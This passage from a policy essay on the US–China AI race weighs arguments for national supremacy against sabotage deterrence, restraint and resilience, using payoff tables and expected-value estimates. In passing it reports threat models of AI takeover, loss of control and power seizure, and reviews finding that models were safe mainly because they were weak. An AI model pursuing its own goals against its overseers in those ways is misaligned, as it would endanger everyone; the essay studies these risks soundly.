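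Suppose China is three months behind when an American company starts such a recursion. By the time a Chinese company starts its own, the American one will have made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old pace. If each new system speeds up the work on the next, the gap will keep growing. Parity could end the same way if one of two equal countries started a few weeks before the other.

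This lead would then have to give the leading country power over others. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter an all-out attack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the nuclear weapons too, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think a first mover's advantage might last for years or even indefinitely. Jim Mitre of the research organization RAND similarly warned senators that AGI might suddenly produce "a decisive wonder weapon" (Washington Times, 2025).

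If all this is right, it supports Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence is an exception among military technologies, because a country that falls behind in a technology that speeds up all research may have no other way to compensate.

The argument needs another step, because a country could also avoid this danger if nobody started a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary halt would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without inspections, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. But they don't conclude that a state should seek a monopoly, because they expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

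### Why being first might not be enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the assumption that some level of AI would defeat everything below it. They suggest that a country whose AI had reached level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If so, the outcome depends on the size of the gap, and a country can protect itself by staying close to the leader.

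Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe used the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that states are unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. Armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* similarly argues that a lead of a few months means little when armed forces take years to absorb new AI. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through a country, not a sprint to AGI. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to change which countries are powerful, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts think.

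These arguments are convincing as long as the pace depends on people and factories. A superintelligence might shorten the delay by designing better factories and reorganizing an army, but people would still have to build the factories.

James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks even a very advanced AI could not overcome nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces with a plan it could never test in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. He concludes that no state could safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, however large its lead in AI. If he is right, Americans and Chinese people don't need supremacy to be safe from conquest. Indonesians have less reason to feel safe, because their country has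 no nuclear weapons.

Nuclear weapons are also a poor defense against an attacker who can't be identified. Fearon expects AI to threaten national security mainly by helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons or turn a society against itself, which a lead over China wouldn't prevent.

Followers can also narrow a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A rival could therefore steal a model. It could also train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation, or sabotage the leader's data centers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, since AI may also help companies defend themselves. They add that recursive self-improvement helps the leading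 state only if the state keeps control of it, which becomes less likely as development speeds up.

Theft and copying would erode a Chinese lead as well as an American one, which is a problem for defenders of supremacy. If leads erode easily, premise 2 is less alarming, and supremacy would be hard to keep anyway. Premise 2 is more alarming if leads last, but then China has as much reason to fear an American lead as the United States has to fear a Chinese one.

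The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years. Drexel (2026) notes in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that many of the bomb's developers had expected a lasting advantage. He also thinks it would have been catastrophic if America's adversaries had built it first. That is a good reason not to let a dangerous rival be the only country with such a weapon, but it doesn't show that one's own country has to remain the only one.

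### The gap in late 2026

Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, which lets anyone download and run them, so comparing open and closed models roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found on December 3, 2026, that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was 177 days behind. Several leading open models since 2024 had been about two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

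Open models trail closed ones by more on private tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its main index in October so that 60 percent of it relied on private questions or answers, the gap grew from 3 points to 12. The leading model scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. In the same month, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap between the two countries at a record low of about 3 percent.

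These measurements all suggest a gap of months, though they exclude models that companies haven't released, which could make the real gap larger or smaller. The United States can't dictate terms to China today, so a lead of this size evidently doesn't amount to supremacy. China would have to catch up and then pull far ahead to gain the decisive lead that premise 2 describes. At the moment, a Chinese official has more reason than an American one to worry about a rival gaining such a lead.

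Distillation may be part of the reason the gap stays small. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts also credit Chinese companies with using their limited computing power more efficiently. If copying explains most of their progress, stopping it would widen the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. But heavy use of distillation is also evidence against an imminent Chinese lead, because a company that depended on copying American models would have trouble getting far ahead of them.

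A lead also does little to protect citizens from models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the browser. Americans would be safer from such attacks if they got the fixes sooner, whichever country had the best model.

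### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states threaten to sabotage any rival project that looks like an attempt at a monopoly, a form of deterrence they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state would begin with espionage, then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data center's computers, cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Building data centers underground would take three to five times as long and still wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

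Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects would protect citizens by stopping the rival before it gained a decisive lead, and it works for a country that is somewhat behind. Its main weakness is the risk of escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI makes data centers very hard to hack, missiles may be the only credible threat left. A government could then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed a dangerous system was being trained there. They also doubt sabotage could stop progress for good, since better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers manage without huge data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades either, and they want states to use the time to agree on inspections.

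Foreigners could suffer serious harm. A Kenyan hospital might lose its records system because it shared a data center with the project under attack, and a war between nuclear powers would endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing these dangers by putting large data centers far from cities, agreeing in advance on what kinds of response to expect, and using inspections to identify data centers that only run ordinary services.

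Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defense. This is a good answer if the rival really is seeking total dominance, but the same argument could justify Chinese sabotage of American data centers if the United States sought supremacy.

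### Restraint

In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen defend a much calmer policy of restraint. Under this policy, a gap between the United States and China matters only if it is large enough to undermine American security. They regard the country as secure because of its favorable position and nuclear weapons, and they don't consider China's pursuit of AI dominance an existential threat. They want the government to build up data centers, energy and supply chains at home, rely more on trade and diplomacy, and avoid military commitments abroad.

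Restraint would protect Americans by making it too dangerous to attack them and by keeping them out of other countries' wars. It would also give China less reason to attack. Its main weakness is its reliance on nuclear deterrence, which defenders of supremacy expect advanced AI to defeat. That reliance is acceptable to someone who agrees with Fearon but not to someone who expects AI to find every submarine.

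The effects on foreigners depend on where they live. Chinese people would face fewer trade restrictions, and other countries could gain from new partnerships to supply chips and minerals. European countries would have to do more to defend themselves, and some might not manage it. The CSIS paper also favors lighter regulation of American AI companies, which could expose people everywhere to more accidents, but someone worried about accidents could combine restraint in foreign policy with stricter safety rules.

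### Rideout and resilience

Frelinger and Mueller propose their "AGI Rideout" strategy to deter wars that AI might provoke, drawing on developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A rival would have less to gain by attacking a country that could withstand disruption and counter new weapons as they appeared. The strategy would protect Americans even if the rival reached AGI first, unless its lead was overwhelming.

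That proviso is the strategy's main weakness. Nobody can prepare a specific defense against a weapon nobody has imagined, and if a rival's AI invented new ones every month, the defenders might not keep up. The strategy would burden most foreigners very little, but some of the countermeasures could look threatening to the rival, as missile defenses did. The government would therefore need to choose and explain them carefully.

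Resilience also helps against criminals and accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national strategy. If a hospital has working backups and staff who have practiced working without computers, an attack on its network may disrupt its work for a day without killing patients. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends regular exercises, reviews after each incident, and cooperation with other countries, including adversaries, on responding to AI incidents as they happen.

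Measures like these barely harm foreigners, and some would help them. But such measures can't stop an invasion, and they protect less well in some areas than in others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that many power and water systems run for years on outdated software because their operators can't shut them down for repairs. They also expect an engineered virus to spread faster than scientists could develop a cure.

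In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, who studies strategy at RAND, proposes combining resilience with promises of restraint on both sides as an alternative to threats of preventive war. This would be much less frightening than mutual sabotage, but each side would need some way to check that the other was keeping its promises.

### What would show that supremacy is necessary

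According to Premise 3, *only* supremacy, which would take away every other country's power to resist, is adequate to meet the duty to protect citizens. Anyone who defends this premise has to show that these alternatives fail even in combination, because a government can pursue several at once. The United States could keep its nuclear deterrent, repair its power grid, and negotiate with China while preparing to sabotage a project that was about to give China a decisive lead.

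Premise 3 needs more support than a forecast that a small lead *could* become decisive, but it doesn't need proof beyond doubt, which might come too late. The case for it would be much stronger if AI began to do most AI research by itself and the leader's advantage on private tests then grew from months to years despite followers' attempts to copy it. The small gaps since 2024 are only weak evidence against the premise, because they were measured on public models and can't show what full recursive self-improvement would do.

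A government could also test whether a small gap matters. It could have its newest model attack copies of a power company's network, defended in one test by a model six months older and in another by a model two years older. If the model six months older usually held out, staying close to the leader would be good protection against that kind of attack. If it nearly always lost, even with well-designed defenses and skilled people helping it, premise 3 would be more plausible. Exercises could also show whether AI can find submarines and mobile launchers whose crews are trying hard to hide them.

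The government would also need to have tried the alternatives, including inspections and better defenses for hospitals. Much of the evidence would be secret, but legislators from different parties and experts from allied countries could examine it. They should also ask whether supremacy is attainable, since a policy that is likely to fail doesn't adequately protect citizens. If the evidence shows only that falling far behind would be dangerous, it justifies keeping up with the leader, which many countries can do at once.

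## When a race endangers the citizens it is meant to protect

Premise 5 is that pursuing supremacy does not endanger citizens more than it protects them. Whether this premise is true depends only on the effects on those citizens, however much weight foreigners deserve.

Partiality is self-defeating when favoring one's own people leaves them worse off. Sometimes one party can cause this alone. A father who lights a bonfire in the living room to keep his children warm endangers them whatever the neighbors do. In other cases, the harm arises only when several parties act the same way. At a concert, each person can see better by standing up, but once everyone stands, nobody sees any better and everyone is less comfortable.

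If racing is like the bonfire, premise 5 is false. If it is like standing up at a concert, each government can truthfully tell its citizens that holding back alone would have left them in more danger, even though the citizens of both countries would be safer if neither government raced. The concert case does not refute premise 5, but the duty that led both governments to race may be flawed.

### Parfit's parents

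The philosopher Derek Parfit examined duties of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his cases, two strangers who can't communicate each have a child facing a lesser harm and a somewhat greater one. Each parent can save either her own child from the lesser harm or the other's child from the greater one. Under common-sense morality, parents should put their own children first. If both do, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child.

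Neither parent has made a mistake about how to help her own child, because each child is better off if her own parent saves her, whatever the other parent does. Parfit has a similar case about benefits, in which each parent can give her own child something good or enable the other parent to give his own child something better. The trouble arises because each parent has an agent-relative duty to protect a different child, not because the parents are selfish.

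Parfit thinks this is a worse fault in a morality than in a theory of self-interest. A theory of self-interest is about what is best for each person, and its advice can be correct even when everyone would do better if nobody followed it. But a morality is meant for people to follow together, so it fails by its own standards if they all follow it successfully and achieve its aims less well as a result.

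He therefore proposes to revise common-sense morality for such cases. Ideally, all the parents should do what is best for all their children, which here means saving each other's children. In practice, a parent should do her part if she believes enough others will do theirs. Parents may still favor their own children when doing so isn't self-defeating.

Suppose that by racing, each of two governments lowers its own citizens' risk of death by one percentage point and raises the risk to the other country's citizens by two. If both race, the citizens of both countries face one extra percentage point of risk, even though each government has done what its duty to its own citizens seemed to require. A government that claims a moral duty to race must answer Parfit's objection, while one that claims only to pursue the national interest can dismiss it.

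Parfit's revision wouldn't require a government to hold back if it expected its rival to race. But governments can talk to each other, unlike the parents in his example. A government that took its duty seriously would try to find out whether its rival was willing to hold back too.

### Four payoff tables

Whether an AI race has this structure depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume and then revise them in three steps. Higher numbers mean better outcomes for one's own country, and their order matters more than their exact values.

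| Outcome | First table | Second table | Third table | Fourth table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one's own country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore "strictly dominant", meaning that it is better whatever the rival does. But when both countries race, each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back, as in Parfit's cases.

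In the second table, the payoff when both sides race falls to 1 because a race is dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a takeover by AI with its own goals, people using obedient AI to seize power, preventive war, a series of disruptions that wears society down, and a gradual handover of control to machines. Getting AI to do what its designers intend would directly address only the first of these. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If it doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

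But racing is still strictly dominant in the second table, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Making a race worse for both sides gives them a stronger reason to agree not to race, but it gives neither side a reason to hold back alone.

In the third table, the payoff for racing alone falls to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring decisive power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer dominant, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing is still weakly dominant, because a country that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better (1 rather than 0) if its rival races. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore choose to race.

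Their conclusion therefore needs support from outside the third table, so they argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the payoffs are taken at face value and the rival would hold back 20 percent of the time if one's own country raced. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more only if it raises the chance of the rival's restraint to at least 47 percent. A verified agreement might raise it that much, but a speech probably wouldn't.

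They also suggest in a footnote that a catastrophe such as human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If the risk of catastrophe lowered the payoff for a mutual race to −1, holding back would be the weakly dominant choice. But a rival racing alone could cause the same catastrophe, so the payoff of 0 for that outcome would have to fall as well, and the choice would depend on how much danger a country adds by joining the race.

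The fourth table raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because countries that cooperate can make AI safer and war less likely. This is a "stag hunt", named after hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Each country does best to do whatever the other does. With these numbers, holding back is better if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of holding back too. However, the payoff of 5 depends on the countries cooperating, which takes more than both declining to race. A government that sees no prospect of an agreement still faces the payoffs in the third table.

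### A test that counts only citizens

To judge premise 5, a government has to compare the danger that racing removes with the danger it adds. As an illustration with made-up figures, let 1 stand for everything citizens now have, including their lives, freedom and prosperity. Suppose living under a rival's dominance would take away 0.3 of this, and racing cuts the chance of such dominance from 30 percent to 15 percent. The expected benefit of racing is then 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045.

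Citizens would lose everything in a total catastrophe. Racing therefore leaves them worse off if it raises the risk of one by more than 4.5 percentage points. An increase of five points is an expected loss of 0.05, which is more than they gain from racing, while an increase of four points is an expected loss of 0.04, which makes racing narrowly worthwhile.

The result depends heavily on how bad a rival's dominance would be. Someone who thinks it would be as bad as death would accept up to 15 extra percentage points of catastrophic risk, while someone who expects the rival to leave citizens mostly alone, and so considers its dominance only a tenth as bad as death, would accept up to 1.5. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Hendrycks and colleagues that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit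 risk of losing control. On the figures above, ten extra points would be worthwhile only if the rival's dominance were more than two-thirds as bad as death.

Winning can also endanger the winner's citizens. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2025) points out that if an AI system could overwhelm foreign armies, the few people controlling it could overwhelm their own country too. A hurried and secret project would make it harder for legislators and courts to restrain them. If racing added a five-point risk of a takeover at home, and such a takeover was as bad as foreign dominance, citizens' expected loss would rise by another 0.015. The break-even risk of catastrophe would fall to three points, so racing would no longer be worthwhile with a four-point risk.

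### What other models add

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that knew this would have good reason to attack the leader's data centers before the project was finished. They see only a few ways to avoid that danger, none of which helps the case for racing. A rival that didn't understand what was at stake wouldn't be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that needs enormous data centers. And a rival that held off attacking because it still hoped to win would be so close behind that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

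On one analysis, a race is a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine, so even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But the threshold is this low because of the 10, which is only an illustration of how much better mutual restraint might be.

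One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports racing. An American government is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The government considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. But if Americans would lose only 30 percent of what they have under Chinese dominance, and China was sure to keep control of its system, the expected loss would be 6 percent from stopping and 10 percent from going ahead, so the government should stop.

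The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-round game between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons and preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. So does letting the countries play repeatedly, even though repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

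*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a country should pause even if its rival races. In the paper's model, a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses is slower but safe. Each country values its own safe victory at 1 and, in the harshest version, a rival's safe victory at 0. For two evenly matched countries that are moderately uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence, the formula favors pausing if they value a catastrophe below about −2.2 on the same scale.

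If, as in the citizen-only test, victory lets citizens keep everything, a rival's dominance leaves them with 0.7 of it and a catastrophe leaves them with nothing, then a catastrophe is worth about −2.3 on Roussel and colleagues' scale. That is slightly worse than the threshold, so the country should pause. If it were half as uncertain about the technology, the threshold would be about −8.9 and it should race. A country that is ahead also has much more reason to slow down than its rival. At the original level of uncertainty, a country with a 75 percent chance of winning on equal terms should pause if a catastrophe is worse than about −0.6, whereas its rival should pause only if a catastrophe is worse than −3.7.

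But in the model, an evenly matched country that "pauses" still has about a 32 percent chance of building superintelligence first, so the pause isn't a complete halt. If the country had no chance, racing would always be better in the harshest version of the model, because the winning rival would bring the same 15 percent risk anyway. The model therefore supports developing carefully while a rival races more than it supports a one-sided moratorium. Its co-authors include Dung and two people affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

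### How dangerous AI development is now

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds that people who expect the first superintelligence to bring dominance and people who expect it to bring extinction mostly agree about how fast AI will improve, but disagree about whether its builders will keep control of it. Someone confident of control will put the added risk of catastrophe near zero, so racing will easily pass the citizen-only test. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without causing either outcome, and on that view both the danger and the benefit of racing are small.

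METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has published two recent reviews of the risks at Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examines the company's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and not because of safeguards or training. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

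METR had much more access to private data for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On the same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

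If people are safe mainly because models are still too weak to do much harm, faster progress will make them less safe unless better safeguards arrive in time. This is a serious reason to worry about speed, but it is weaker evidence about a race between countries, since Anthropic would be competing with OpenAI even if China had no AI industry.

Nobody has measured how much risk a national race adds. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those answers concern the total risk, not the part due to racing. Still, if racing raised the total from 10 to 15 percent, it would fail the citizen-only test.

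Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, suggests that a faster race could prevent miscalculation, though her point concerns war more than accidents. If both are right, racing lowers the danger of war to citizens but raises the danger of accidents, and a government has to weigh the two.

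### Whether China is racing

A race protects citizens from a rival's dominance only if the rival might otherwise achieve it. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither Chinese public statements nor the available evidence on investment supported the view that China was racing to artificial general intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe three conditions they would not expect in a real race: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies released many of their best models for anyone to download.

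In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least in public. Two of them also wrote the payoff tables, so this isn't independent confirmation. Rendall and colleagues also note that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat, so a government acting as a trustee for its citizens would want another assessment of it.

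Some of the evidence is less reassuring. Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, but China proposed its own AI export controls the same month. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion in investment. One company's ambitions don't amount to a national program, though, and giving models away would be an odd way to pursue supremacy. Public evidence therefore counts strongly against an open crash program in China, but we can learn much less from it about a secret one or about what Chinese leaders would do if they came to believe that the United States was racing.

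### Matching a rival that is certain to race

Defenders of racing can reply that this argument doesn't apply if China will race whatever the United States does. Americans would then face most of the danger anyway, and holding back would only add the danger of Chinese dominance. Katzke and Futerman's payoffs support this reply: if China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the same payoffs but decline to say what a country should do when its rival races, partly because a catastrophe may be worse than losing.

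The reply is sound if a second racer adds little danger. Suppose China's race alone carried a 10 percent risk of total catastrophe and an American race would bring the total to 13 percent. On the earlier figures, the American race would be worth the extra three points of risk for Americans. But if each country hurried more because the other was close, the total might reach 16 percent, and the American race would then leave Americans worse off even though China was certain to race. Aschenbrenner proposes to deal with this pressure by getting far enough ahead to use part of the lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use it that way, given how little concern it has shown about whether superintelligence would follow human intentions.

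The reply also depends on certainty about what the rival will do, which governments rarely have. If Washington sees a 30 percent chance that Beijing will hold back, the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's fourth table narrowly favor racing, while Katzke and Futerman's strongly favor restraint. Treating a rival as certain to race can also lead it to race, because an American crash program would give Chinese leaders strong evidence that they needed one too.

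Even if a rival is certain to race, a government has other ways to protect its people. It can keep its own AI close to the frontier without trying to be first regardless of the risks, deter attacks, or make the country more resilient, as Frelinger and Mueller propose. It can also help make the rival's project safer. Rendall and colleagues recall that during the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Preventing an accidental Soviet launch was in Americans' interest, and so is preventing China from losing control of an AI system.

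If a shared safety method cut the risk from China's project from 10 percent to 6 percent, Americans would gain 0.04. That is almost as much as the 0.045 they stood to gain from racing, and it avoids the danger of a second race. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so the government would have to choose methods that did little to speed up the rival.
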